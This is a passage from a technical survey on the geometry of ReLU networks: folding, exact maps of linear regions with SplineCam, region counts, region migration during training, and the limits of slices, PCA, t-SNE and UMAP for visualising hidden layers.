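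Many neurons in the trained networks showed this shape, while histograms from untrained networks were close to a single bell curve. To check this across all neurons, Keup and Helias used Hartigan's dip statistic, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. Across ten networks, it tended to be higher after training. The number of directions in which the hidden representations varied also increased strongly, as one would expect if the layers bend the data into spare dimensions.

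The extra peaks could also come from the cards themselves. Suits and ranks take only a few separate values, so a neuron that responds mainly to one card will have a histogram with several peaks even if it has nothing to do with folding. Keup and Helias mention this problem. Untrained networks receive the same cards and don't show the peaks, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because training could make neurons respond mainly to particular cards.

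Another prediction was less successful. A neuron that folds the data should be neither parallel nor perpendicular to the directions in which the data varies. Neurons with large dips tended to have such intermediate angles, but so did neurons with small dips. Keup and Helias suggest that the layers may not be wide enough to distinguish the two groups by angle.

They then silenced ten neurons at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. The intact networks scored an average of 0.97 out of 1, excluding the three flush classes. Silencing ten neurons with large dips reduced the score considerably, while silencing ten with small dips had little effect.

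Unlike the histograms, this test intervenes in the network, so it shows that the two-peaked neurons matter more to its output. But silencing a neuron removes all the information it carries as well as its crease. Two-peaked neurons might matter because they have larger weights or distinguish the classes better in some other way. A more specific test would replace ReLU with a straight line in the chosen neurons, which would remove the crease but let the signal through. If accuracy fell as much as it did when the neurons were silenced, the crease would be the likely reason.

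### Two meanings of folding

The disc network is the clearest case of folding in Keup and Helias's sense, yet it has only one hidden layer, so its space folding measure is 0 on every path. The two approaches evidently don't measure the same thing. Nor does the space folding measure tell us whether a network lays separate inputs on top of each other, as four small networks acting on the segment from 0 to 1 show:

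| Network | Do different inputs merge? | Space folding |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1/2) | No, the layer only creases the segment | 0 |
| The same layer, followed by the tent's affine readout | Yes, x merges with 1 − x | 0 |
| Two tent layers | Yes, x merges with 1 − x | 1/3 |
| Two layers, where one neuron in the second layer passes x on unchanged | No | 1/3 |

In the last network, the other neuron in the second layer is the same as in the two-tent network. It is on only between x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, so it switches twice and raises the measure. But no inputs merge, because the first neuron still outputs x.

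A positive score therefore means that some neuron's boundary bends back across the path, while a two-peaked histogram means that a class lies on both sides of a neuron's crease. Either could occur with or without the many-to-one folding that gives the tent networks their huge number of regions. To detect that folding, we would have to check whether distant inputs have the same hidden representation.

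It is also unclear whether folding makes networks more accurate. Lewandowski and colleagues found that folding increases with depth and during training, but they did not vary it while holding everything else fixed. Later work can make the connection sound firmer than it is. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes networks that handle new data better as having "greater degrees of space folding", and treats the folds as a sign of what the networks have learned to ignore. In the original digit experiment, folding increased with depth, but the ten-layer network was the least accurate with the chosen seed.

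Milkert and colleagues came closer to testing whether folding causes better performance by forcing networks to fold, which reduced errors on curves that suit the tent construction. The other two groups describe experiments that could go further. Keup and Helias suggest restricting the weight matrices during training to a type that rules out shear. If the networks still learned just as well, shear could hardly be essential. Lewandowski and colleagues discuss encouraging folding within classes and penalising it between classes. If this made networks more accurate on new images than otherwise identical ones, it would be much better evidence that folding helps.

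## Exact maps of linear regions and decision boundaries

Any method that tests separate points can miss a narrow region between them. For a ReLU network with two inputs, we can avoid this by calculating every region's boundary.

Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line. For later neurons, suppose that the first layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) and that a second-layer neuron has weights v and bias c. Let D be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer neuron that is on, and zeros everywhere else. The second-layer neuron switches where

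v · D(Wx + b) + c = 0

While the first layer's activation pattern stays the same, D is constant and the equation describes a straight line. Where this line crosses a first-layer neuron's line, one entry of D changes and the line changes direction. It stays connected because the first-layer neuron's output is zero at the crossing. Researchers call the result a bent hyperplane, or in two dimensions a bent line. A third-layer neuron's line can bend wherever it crosses a line from either of the first two layers.

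### Three lines and a ring

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The following weights give the same arrangement:

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
second-layer neuron = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1)

The first three neurons' lines form a triangle with six regions around it. Three neurons have eight possible activation patterns, but all three can't be on at once, because two negative inputs can't add up to more than 1. This leaves seven regions. In each one, we can work out the second-layer neuron's value before ReLU and find where it equals zero:

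| First-layer neurons on | Second-layer value before ReLU | Where it equals zero |
|---|---|---|
| None (the triangle) | −1 | Nowhere |
| h₁ | −x₁ − 1 | From (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) |
| h₁ and h₃ | x₂ − 2 | From (−1, 2) to (0, 2) |
| h₃ | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | From (0, 2) to (2, 0) |
| h₂ and h₃ | x₁ − 2 | From (2, 0) to (2, −1) |
| h₂ | −x₂ − 1 | From (2, −1) to (0, −1) |
| h₁ and h₂ | −x₁ − x₂ − 1 | From (0, −1) to (−1, 0) |

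The six segments join into a closed ring around the triangle, with each corner on one of the first three lines. The ring cuts six regions in two, making 13 in total, whereas four straight lines could make at most 11.

These 13 are activation regions, meaning that all the inputs in each one share an activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that researchers often confuse activation regions with linear regions. If the second-layer neuron is the network's only output, the output is zero everywhere inside the ring, so the seven activation regions there form a single linear region. Together with the six regions outside, that makes seven linear regions. The two counts are usually much closer in larger networks. The methods below find activation regions, so "region" means "activation region" from here on.

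### SplineCam step by step

The same calculation works for deeper networks if we finish each layer before starting the next. Hanin and Rolnick kept a list of regions and the affine function that applied on each, and added neurons one at a time. A new neuron cuts a region if the neuron's value is positive at one corner of the region and negative at another.

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, introduced a program that does this for much larger networks:

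1. **Choose a slice.** The user picks a polygon on a flat plane through the input space, such as the plane through three photographs. Two coordinates fix each point on the plane, so the network becomes a function of two inputs.
2. **Draw the first layer.** Each neuron gives a straight line on the slice, unless its line misses the polygon. The program calculates where the lines cross each other and the polygon's edge, then joins neighbouring crossings along each line.
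3. **Find the regions.** The program takes one segment and searches for the shortest route between its two ends along other segments. The segment and the route together enclose a region. It repeats the search from each new segment until it has found the regions on both sides.
4. **Add the next layer.** In each region, the program calculates the affine map that the layers so far apply. It uses this to draw the next layer's neurons as straight lines across the region, then repeats steps 2 and 3 inside it.
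5. **Draw the decision boundary.** For a network with two classes, the program pulls the output's straight boundary back to each region in the same way. The segments join up to form the decision boundary on the slice.

SplineCam works for networks whose activation functions are made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value. It also handles convolutional layers and residual connections. In principle it covers max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, but Humayun and colleagues replaced it in the image classifiers VGG11 and VGG16. Their maps of these two networks are therefore exact only for the modified versions.

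The cost depends heavily on the network's size:

| Network | Regions found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| Five-layer cat classifier, three slices | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
| VGG16, with 138 million parameters | About 1,000 | About 7 minutes |

These times come from a machine with eight graphics processors. For VGG11, the time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the slice.

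### A boundary between two kinds of cat

The cat classifier is a convolutional network that classifies 64 × 64 pixel photographs as tabby or Egyptian cats. Each slice passes through three of the photographs. The decision boundary looks like a jagged curve, but it is the pullback of a flat hyperplane in the last layer, as Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk explain in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024).

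Humayun and colleagues mapped two slices at several stages of training. The decision boundary hardly moved between 50 and 100 passes through the data. It shifted suddenly between passes 100 and 150, and on one slice it left the window. It stayed almost the same between passes 200 and 300.

An exact boundary also lets us pick out inputs for which the network scores two classes equally. In a digit classifier, some of the points on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, which suggests the boundary is misplaced there. In a clothing classifier, points on the boundary between tops and trousers looked like a mixture of the two, as one would hope.

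SplineCam can map the whole input window of a network with only two inputs. Humayun and colleagues trained two networks of the same size to calculate a point's distance from the outline of a shape. The network that learned the more complicated outline had many more regions.

Another small network learned to reproduce a picture from pixel coordinates. In one version, Humayun and colleagues first passed the coordinates through repeating waves, built from straight pieces to keep the map exact. Some neurons' lines then repeated across the picture, because each wave lays many strips of the picture on top of each other and one cut can appear in many places, as in the tent networks. But here people designed the folds, and training only chose where to cut the folded picture.

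### How many neighbours a region has

Two regions are neighbours if they share an edge, or a flat face in higher dimensions. Gaines and Bi proved that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever its width and depth. The theorem holds for all weights except special cases that almost never occur when weights are chosen at random.

In two dimensions, we can prove this by counting edges as we add neurons one at a time. When a new line passes through r regions, it cuts each in two, which adds r regions. It also adds r edges of its own and cuts at most r existing edges in two, so the number of edges grows by at most 2r. Since we start with one region and no edges, there are always fewer than two edges per region. Each edge separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is below four. The example above has 21 edges and 13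 regions, so the average is 42/13, or about 3.2.

Trained networks come close to the limit. In networks with four layers of 16 neurons, Gaines and Bi found an average of 3.94 neighbours with two inputs and 9.80 with five.

They also found that regions containing training data tend to have more than 2d neighbours. They tested a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight numbers, and classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For the two image classifiers, they mapped only the last few layers, whose inputs were hidden representations of five numbers for digits and ten for photographs.

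Some of this difference would arise by chance. A data point is more likely to land in a large region than a small one, and large regions tend to have more neighbours. If random lines cut up a plane, the regions have four sides on average, but the region around any chosen point averages about 4.9. Training seems to add to this effect. When Gaines and Bi redrew the digit map after each pass through the data, more and more of the data lay in regions with many neighbours.

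They mapped every region only for the digit classifier. For the other two networks, they stopped searching after 8 million regions and then added those containing the sampled data. The house-price network has one layer of 128 neurons, which divides its eight-dimensional input space into about 1.5 trillion regions, so the search covered about one in 190,000. Because the search found only regions near its starting point, those without data may not be typical of the whole network.

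### Far fewer regions than the maximum

Gaines and Bi's counts for networks with two inputs show how little depth adds in practice. They trained five networks of each design to separate three clusters of points and counted every region on the plane. The last column gives the number of regions from a single layer with the same number of neurons:

| Network | Average regions after training | One layer, same number of neurons |
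|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 | 137 | 137 |
| 2 layers of 16 | 541 | 529 |
| 3 layers of 16 | 1,141 | 1,177 |
| 4 layers of 16 | 2,128 | 2,081 |

Hand-chosen weights can give the last network at least 35.9 million regions.

Hanin and Rolnick had predicted this pattern. In their first paper on the subject, Hanin and Rolnick expected the number of regions in a slice to be roughly the square of the number of neurons. For a digit classifier with three layers of 64 neurons, this is about 40,000, and they found a number of that order. Their second paper gives a more precise estimate of N²/2 for N neurons, which is about what N straight lines produce. It also proves that, for random weights and d inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

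(TN)ᵈ / d!

when N is at least d. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' values change and how concentrated their biases are. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect T.

The reason is that a neuron adds many regions only if its value crosses zero many times. To do so, the value must either swing widely or make small swings centred very precisely on zero. This happens at every layer of the tent networks, but it rarely happens with random weights, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that it is hard to learn through training.

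Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points on a plane, a task where extra regions should help. The estimate for these 96 neurons is 4,608 regions. Training raised the number, more so when there was more to memorise, but only by a small factor. When the task became too hard, the networks failed to learn it instead of producing vastly more regions. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help mainly by making training easier, not by allowing more complicated functions.

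The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes later extensions of these results. Tseran and Montúfar found similar results for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions, and Tiwari and Konidaris applied the earlier results to data on manifolds.

On the same slice through a space of clothing images, Humayun and colleagues found 28,222 regions for a convolutional network and 1,364 for a fully connected one, even though the convolutional network had fewer weights. A convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions in the image, so it has many more neurons per weight. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem doesn't cover shared weights, but if the number of regions depends on the number of neurons here too, that would explain why the convolutional network had more.

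### How regions move during training

The number of regions can stay almost constant while the regions move. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number fell slightly and then recovered during 20 passes through the handwritten digits. The average distance from an input to the nearest edge of a region rose and then fell, staying between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks for much longer to study grokking, or delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. They found a similar delay for adversarial inputs. Networks that already classified ordinary test images well later became more accurate on adversarially altered ones.

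To follow the regions, they measured what they call local complexity. They placed points a short distance from an image in several directions, passed them through the network, and counted the neurons that were on for some of these points and off for others. This is an estimate, because later layers distort the small neighbourhood around the image, but the distortion is slight if the neighbourhood is small enough. Local complexity usually changed in three phases:

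1. It fell soon after training began, although this phase was missing in some networks.
2. It rose around the data until the network had fitted the training examples.
3. It fell again as the neurons' lines moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration.

In a four-layer digit classifier, the linear regions began to migrate and the network began to do better on altered images after about 10,000 weight updates. SplineCam maps showed large regions around the training images and a dense band of small ones along the decision boundary. Balestriero and colleagues report that the number of regions in one mapped window halved when training continued for about 37 times longer than it took to fit the data.

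This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hanin and Rolnick's steadier counts. Their 20 passes come to about 9,400 updates, so they may have stopped just before migration would have begun. The two groups also used different networks and amounts of data, so the comparison is rough.

The word "always" in the title is too strong. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to a convolutional network, it no longer became robust to altered images, which they attribute to batch normalisation repeatedly moving the neurons' lines back towards the data. They have no theory of why migration happens so late. It makes sense for a classifier to put its bends near the boundary, where its output has to change, but that would be just as useful earlier in training.

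Another difficulty is that they created the altered images by following the network's gradients. Such an attack can fail because the gradients are too small to follow, even if the network is still easy to fool. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack, and still found that robustness increased as the regions migrated. Small gradients are therefore a less likely explanation.

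They also propose a cause. Some networks develop a few hidden values that are far larger than the rest, known as massive activations. The distance from a hidden representation h to the place where a neuron switches is

|w · h + b| / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's weights, b is its bias and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Take a neuron with weights (1, 1) and no bias. The point (1, −0.5) is about 0.35 from its line, while (100, −0.5) is about 70 away. One very large value can therefore move the data away from many neurons' lines at once. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that this works in every layer of a simple residual network if the value is large enough and every neuron gives it enough weight.

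To test the idea, they zeroed the largest value entering the last layer of a trained digit classifier. The number of regions in a slice rose from 3,083 to 4,558, and the lines crowded around the data again. In a small image transformer, removing the four largest values raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0, while removing four random values left it at 47.2. The share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 40% to 22%.

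This is good evidence that massive activations keep the neurons' lines away from the data. It is weaker evidence that they make networks robust, because removing them also reduced the transformer's ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, and a damaged network might be easier to fool for other reasons. The proposal also doesn't explain the timing, because Fahradyan and colleagues don't know what makes the large values appear. They report the same pattern in language models.

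### Too many regions, or none at all

A complete map quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Gaines and Bi's networks with four layers of 16 neurons had these average numbers of regions:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 |
| 3 | 54,900 |
| 4 | 624,000 |
| 5 | 5.03 million |

Their algorithm starts in one region, finds which neurons' bent hyperplanes form its faces, and crosses each face to reach a neighbouring region. It has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every neuron in every region. Mapping the largest networks took up to 12 hours on 32 processors, and even a small photograph supplies thousands of inputs. Researchers therefore map only a two-dimensional slice of the input space, or only the last few layers of the network.

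A network with a smooth activation function such as GELU generally has no regions on which it is exactly affine, because the function curves gradually and has no corners. Replacing the smooth function with short straight pieces makes an exact map possible, but only of the modified network.

Another approach is to record where the number entering each GELU neuron changes sign. Humayun and colleagues did this for local complexity and saw much the same phases as with ReLU. GELU bends most sharply at zero, so these lines show where a neuron contributes most curvature, but the network also curves on either side of them. Balestriero and colleagues mention a third approach, which extends the theory to some smooth functions by treating a neuron's choice between straight pieces as probabilistic.

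## Plotting layers that have more than three dimensions

Plotting a layer with 512 neurons would take 512 axes, but a page has only two. Researchers can take a slice, which shows only the points on a flat plane through the space and keeps their true distances. They can also use a projection, which shows every point but doesn't preserve the distances between them. They mostly slice the input space, because they can run the network on any point in the slice. They mostly project hidden layers, because a few hundred hidden representations almost never lie on one plane.

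### A plane through three photographs

SplineCam calculates every region on a slice exactly, but it is simpler to run the network at many points and colour each one by the predicted class. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, did this with CIFAR-10 photographs:

1. Pick three training photographs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. Let v = x₂ − x₁. Take x₃ − x₁, subtract the part of it that runs parallel to v, and call the remainder w. The directions v and w are then perpendicular.
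3. Each point on the plane is x₁ + av + bw for some numbers a and b. Let both run from −0.1 to 1.1, which takes in the three photographs and a small margin.
4. Run the network at 2,500 of these points and colour each by its predicted class.

The choice of plane strongly affects what a slice shows, because the interesting boundaries are near real photographs. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the three photographs before taking the slices, the slices were almost uniform. They also prove that a network whose output changes smoothly gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels.

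They then asked whether separately trained networks draw similar boundaries. They trained each design several times from different random weights and measured how often two runs predicted the same class, averaged over 500 planes:

| Network | Agreement between runs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Small vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
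| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Convolutional networks of different designs also agreed well with one another, while the other types produced noticeably different regions. Some agreement is unavoidable, because two networks that both classify the three photographs correctly must agree around them. But accuracy can't explain all of the agreement, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the transformer and agreed with itself less. These results cover only predicted classes, not hidden layers.

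The similarity disappeared in one case. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training photographs wrong labels and varied the width of ResNet-18. When the network was only just wide enough to fit most of its training data, the slices broke into many small pieces that differed between runs. At the standard width, about six times larger, there were far fewer pieces, and they were similar across runs again.

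Planes through photographs also tend to miss the directions in which a network is easiest to fool. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found 200 directions in which the boundaries of a CIFAR-10 classifier curve most. Alterations designed to fool the network had 64% of their length within these directions, compared with 25% for random changes. The figure was only 10% for the difference between two photographs, and a plane through three photographs is built from such differences.

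Paiton and colleagues searched directly for the nearest boundary. For an ordinarily trained network, they found about 50 perpendicular directions in which a change too small to notice altered the predicted class. A photograph can therefore appear far from the boundary in one slice but very close to it in another.

### When one region looks like two

In a three-dimensional example, class A fills an upright U-shaped tube and class B fills the space outside it. A horizontal plane through the two arms shows two separate discs of class A with class B between them, although the tube joins them lower down. A vertical plane through both arms shows the whole U.

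A slice can make a connected region look like separate pieces, because the path between two points may run outside the slice. Two points in the same piece on the slice are connected in the full space too, because the path between them on the slice also exists there.

Fawzi and colleagues studied a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On one slice, the straight line between two images with the same predicted class crossed four other regions. They looked for a path that stayed within the class by moving the line's midpoint to a nearby point of that class, then repeating this for each half until every point they checked was in the class. They found a path for all 3,000 pairs, including pairs in which they had altered one image to fool the network.

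A slice can also show a hole that the full region doesn't have. A horizontal slice through a bowl is a ring, even though the bowl has a bottom. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, linked four images of the same predicted class into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed in that class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. To check that the method could detect a hole, they put one into a test region, and the method didn't fill the loops around it. They checked the surfaces only at sampled points, so they could have missed very small holes.

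The pieces that Somepalli and colleagues counted may therefore be connected outside the plane. Nobody in these studies looked for paths between the pieces in networks trained on wrong labels, so the counts measure how often the class changes across a plane, not how many separate regions exist in the full input space.

The choice of photographs also affects such counts. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a straight line between two images is more likely to cross the boundary several times if the images come from the test set. Somepalli and colleagues used training photographs, so their slices may look tidier than slices through new photographs would.

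### When separate classes look mixed

Projections cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a separation that exists. No tanh or ReLU network with two neurons per layer can separate the disc from the ring, but if the disc is lifted 0.8 above the ring, a flat cut at height 0.4 separates them. Seen from above, though, the disc still appears inside the ring, just as it did before the lift.

A linear projection multiplies each hidden representation x by a matrix P with two rows. If a straight line separates two classes in the plot, then some vector w and number c give w · (Px) + c a different sign for each class. This expression equals (Pᵀw) · x + c, which is an affine function of x, so a flat boundary also separates the plotted points by class in the full layer. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full layer.

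Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the projection that keeps the most variance, but this doesn't prevent the problem. If the disc and ring have equal numbers of evenly spread points, the variance is 0.19 along each horizontal axis and 0.16 along the vertical one. PCA therefore projects the points straight down, producing a plot that keeps 71% of the variance but completely hides the separation.

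A two-axis plot of a wide layer may keep almost none of the variance. If the points spread evenly over 512 dimensions, any two perpendicular axes hold 2/512 of the variance, or 0.4%. Real data is less even. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs into lists of 768 numbers. The best two directions held only 6.6% of the variance, though that is about 25 times what an even spread would give.

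### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, place points on the page so that near neighbours stay together. t-SNE works roughly as follows:

1. For each point i, give every other point j a share of i's attention that falls quickly with distance. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours get a substantial share.
2. Calculate similar shares from the positions on the page.
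3. Move the points on the page to make the two sets of shares match as closely as possible.

UMAP is a related method that pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter. De Bodt and colleagues compared the methods on several data sets. t-SNE kept local neighbourhoods best, while PCA was among the best at keeping the overall layout. In data on mouse brain cells, PCA clearly showed three major classes. t-SNE and UMAP split the cells into about a dozen families but didn't show which families belong to which class.

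| Method | What it preserves best | What the plot can't tell us |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance and overall layout | Whether overlapping classes are mixed in the layer |
| t-SNE | Near neighbours | How far apart clusters are, or how extreme an outlier is |
| UMAP | Near neighbours | How far apart or how tight clusters are |

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how badly the spacing can mislead. In the first step above, point j's share of point i's attention is

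exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, σᵢ sets the size of i's neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all points other than i. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The plot therefore can't change.

Suppose that points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. Points in different clusters were three times as far apart as points in the same cluster, and now they are only 4% further apart, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot from both sets of distances. Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. However, earlier theorems guarantee that sufficiently well-separated, rounded clusters stay separate in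 the plot.

People often draw conclusions that these plots can't support. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters even when the method doesn't preserve them. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to plot a hidden layer of 24 neurons in a network that distinguishes 4s from 9s, and described the clusters as "linearly separable". But t-SNE doesn't keep straight lines straight, so clusters that a straight line separates in the plot may not be separated by a flat boundary in the layer itself. The network's accuracy is better evidence, because its output neuron divides the 24-dimensional space with a single flat boundary.

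### The Grand Tour

We can avoid depending on one linear projection by looking at many. The Grand Tour, a technique from the 1980s, slowly rotates the data in its full space and plots two coordinates at each moment. Given enough time, it shows the data from every angle, so it would show the lifted disc from the side. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) adapted the technique to image classifiers with ten classes.

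The final layer of each classifier outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1. An input that the network assigns to one class with a probability of 1 lands at that class's corner. Each projection sends the ten corners to ten spots on the screen, and every other input lands at an average of these spots, weighted by its probabilities. An input with probabilities of 50% for sandal and 50% for trainer lands halfway between those two spots. Users can drag the spots to get a better view.

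In one such view, images of sandals, trainers and ankle boots formed a triangle. Most of the uncertain images lay along its edges, so the network was usually undecided between only two of the three classes. Images of pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the middle of their triangle, which shows that the network confused all three.

A linear projection makes movement on the screen easy to interpret. If an input's hidden representation changes by d while the projection P stays fixed, its position on the screen changes by Pd, regardless of where the other points are. In t-SNE and UMAP, each position depends on the whole data set, so a change in one class can move every point. However, a linear projection hides any movement perpendicular to the screen.

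Li and colleagues used this to watch a digit classifier train. It learned eight of the digits early, but started to recognise 1s only on the 14th pass through the data and 7s on the 21st. In a fixed linear projection, the 1s and 7s each moved to their own corner on those passes. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same passes, these changes were hard to spot because so many points moved. Those plots also kept changing after the 30th pass, when the network had begun to stabilise.

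Separate error curves for each digit confirm the two jumps seen in the animation, although one would have to think of plotting them. For CIFAR-10, the tour showed most training photographs settling in their corners while test photographs kept moving back and forth, a sign that the network had overfitted its training data.

Animating the change from one layer to the next is harder because the layers have different axes, and sliding the points steadily between them can misrepresent a rotation, as it can when animating a single layer. Li and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The tour already rotates the data, so they choose views of the two layers that cancel both rotations and show only the stretch. For example, if the weights send every x to −x, every stretch factor is 1 and the picture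 stays still.

Hiding the rotations makes the animation calmer, but they can affect what ReLU does to a point. ReLU leaves (1, 1) where it is and sends (−1, −1) to the origin, so a half-turn before ReLU can change whether a point stays in place or collapses to the origin. The viewer sees the resulting movement without seeing the rotation that caused it.

With the layers aligned, Li and colleagues traced a group of shoes backwards through a clothing classifier and found that it was already separate from the other clothes at layer 5. The gap they saw does separate the plotted images in that layer, but the shoes might also have been separable in an earlier layer, from an angle that nobody tried.

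Wider layers are harder to plot mainly because they have so many pairs of axes to plot against each other. Ten axes give 45 pairs, and 512 axes give 130,816. Li and colleagues suggest using a nonlinear method to reduce a wide layer to fewer dimensions and then touring the result, but the tour would include any distortions that method introduced.

### Measuring groups without plotting them

Another approach is to calculate the shape of the data in all its dimensions and plot only the results. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) does this for the number of separate groups, the simplest of the Betti numbers that other researchers have tracked through networks. The method joins any two hidden representations within some threshold distance of each other, then gradually raises it and records which groups merge. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the first two merge at a threshold of 1, and the third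 joins them at 4. By default, HOLE measures distance by the angle between hidden representations.

It then compares the groups with the true classes using two scores. Purity is the share of points that belong to the most common class in their group. Homogeneity is the share of points that are in the largest group of their own class. HOLE picks the threshold with the highest value of

0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity

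Athreya and Rosen applied this to 200 CIFAR-10 photographs in a vision transformer that was 96% accurate. Homogeneity was around 0.05 in the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11. They conclude that the network brings the classes together in these two layers.

The rise may look sharper than it is because of how HOLE picks the threshold. If every photograph is its own group, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, for a combined score of 0.715. If a middle layer could form groups with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5, it would have a lot of structure, but the combined score would be only 0.71. HOLE would therefore choose the single photographs and report a homogeneity of 0.05.

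The scores can still show changes that barely affect accuracy. When Athreya and Rosen stored the transformer's weights less precisely to save memory, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. But separate groups aren't necessarily linearly separable. With enough points and straight-line distance, the original flat disc and ring would form two perfect groups, even though no straight line can separate them.

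### Checks for any plot of a wide layer

- Find out how the author chose the view. For a slice, look at several other planes through the same inputs. For PCA, ask what share of the variance the plot keeps.
- Redraw a t-SNE or UMAP plot from a different random start, and again after adding a little noise to the data. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) gives a reason to do both: clusters sometimes change from run to run, but a plot can also be very stable while fitting noise.
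- Test the claimed pattern in the full layer. If two clusters look far apart, calculate their distance. If two classes look separable, fit a flat boundary using all the neurons and test it on new inputs. New inputs are essential because a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can separate almost any 513 points, however we label them.
- Make the same plot for an untrained network. If the pattern is already there, training didn't create it.

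## Whether larger networks behave as the small pictures suggest

In the pictures of small networks, each layer makes the classes a little easier to divide, until a straight line can separate them. We can check whether large networks do the same by calculating separability and dimension, which works for a layer of any width and doesn't require a plot.

### Separation from layer to layer

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured how many kinds of object each layer of an image classifier could tell apart. The hidden representations of many photographs of one kind of object form what they call an object manifold. Suppose we label each of P objects 0 or 1 at random and look for a flat boundary between the two labels in a layer of N neurons. For large P and N, one almost always exists if P/N is below a critical value,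 and almost never exists above it. This critical value is the layer's capacity, and it depends on the shape of the manifolds:

- If all the photographs of an object land on one point, the capacity is 2 objects per neuron, the highest possible.
- If each object is a cloud of M unrelated points, the capacity is 2/M.
- If each manifold is a flat space with D dimensions that extends without limit, the capacity is 1/(D + 1/2).

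By the last formula, a layer of 4,096 neurons could separate about 51 objects with 80 dimensions each, or about 200 objects with 20 dimensions each.

In AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the manifolds had an average dimension above 80 in the early layers and about 20 in the last hidden layer. They also became smaller relative to the distances between them. The capacity was about the same for the raw pixels as for unrelated points, but roughly ten times higher in the last layers.

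Width alone can make classes separable. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) reports that separation becomes more likely as the number of dimensions grows. To control for this, Cohen and colleagues tested an untrained AlexNet, and a trained one with the photographs shuffled among the objects. Separability barely improved from layer to layer in either case. Training therefore makes real classes easier to separate, as the small pictures suggest, but the progress was uneven. Most of the gain in AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16 came in the last layers.

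He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found much steadier progress using a different measure, which they call separation fuzziness. For data on a line, it is the variance within the classes divided by the variance between the class averages. In more dimensions, it is

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_w and S_b are matrices that describe the variation within and between classes. The symbol ⁺ stands for a kind of inverse that ignores directions in which the class averages don't differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries.

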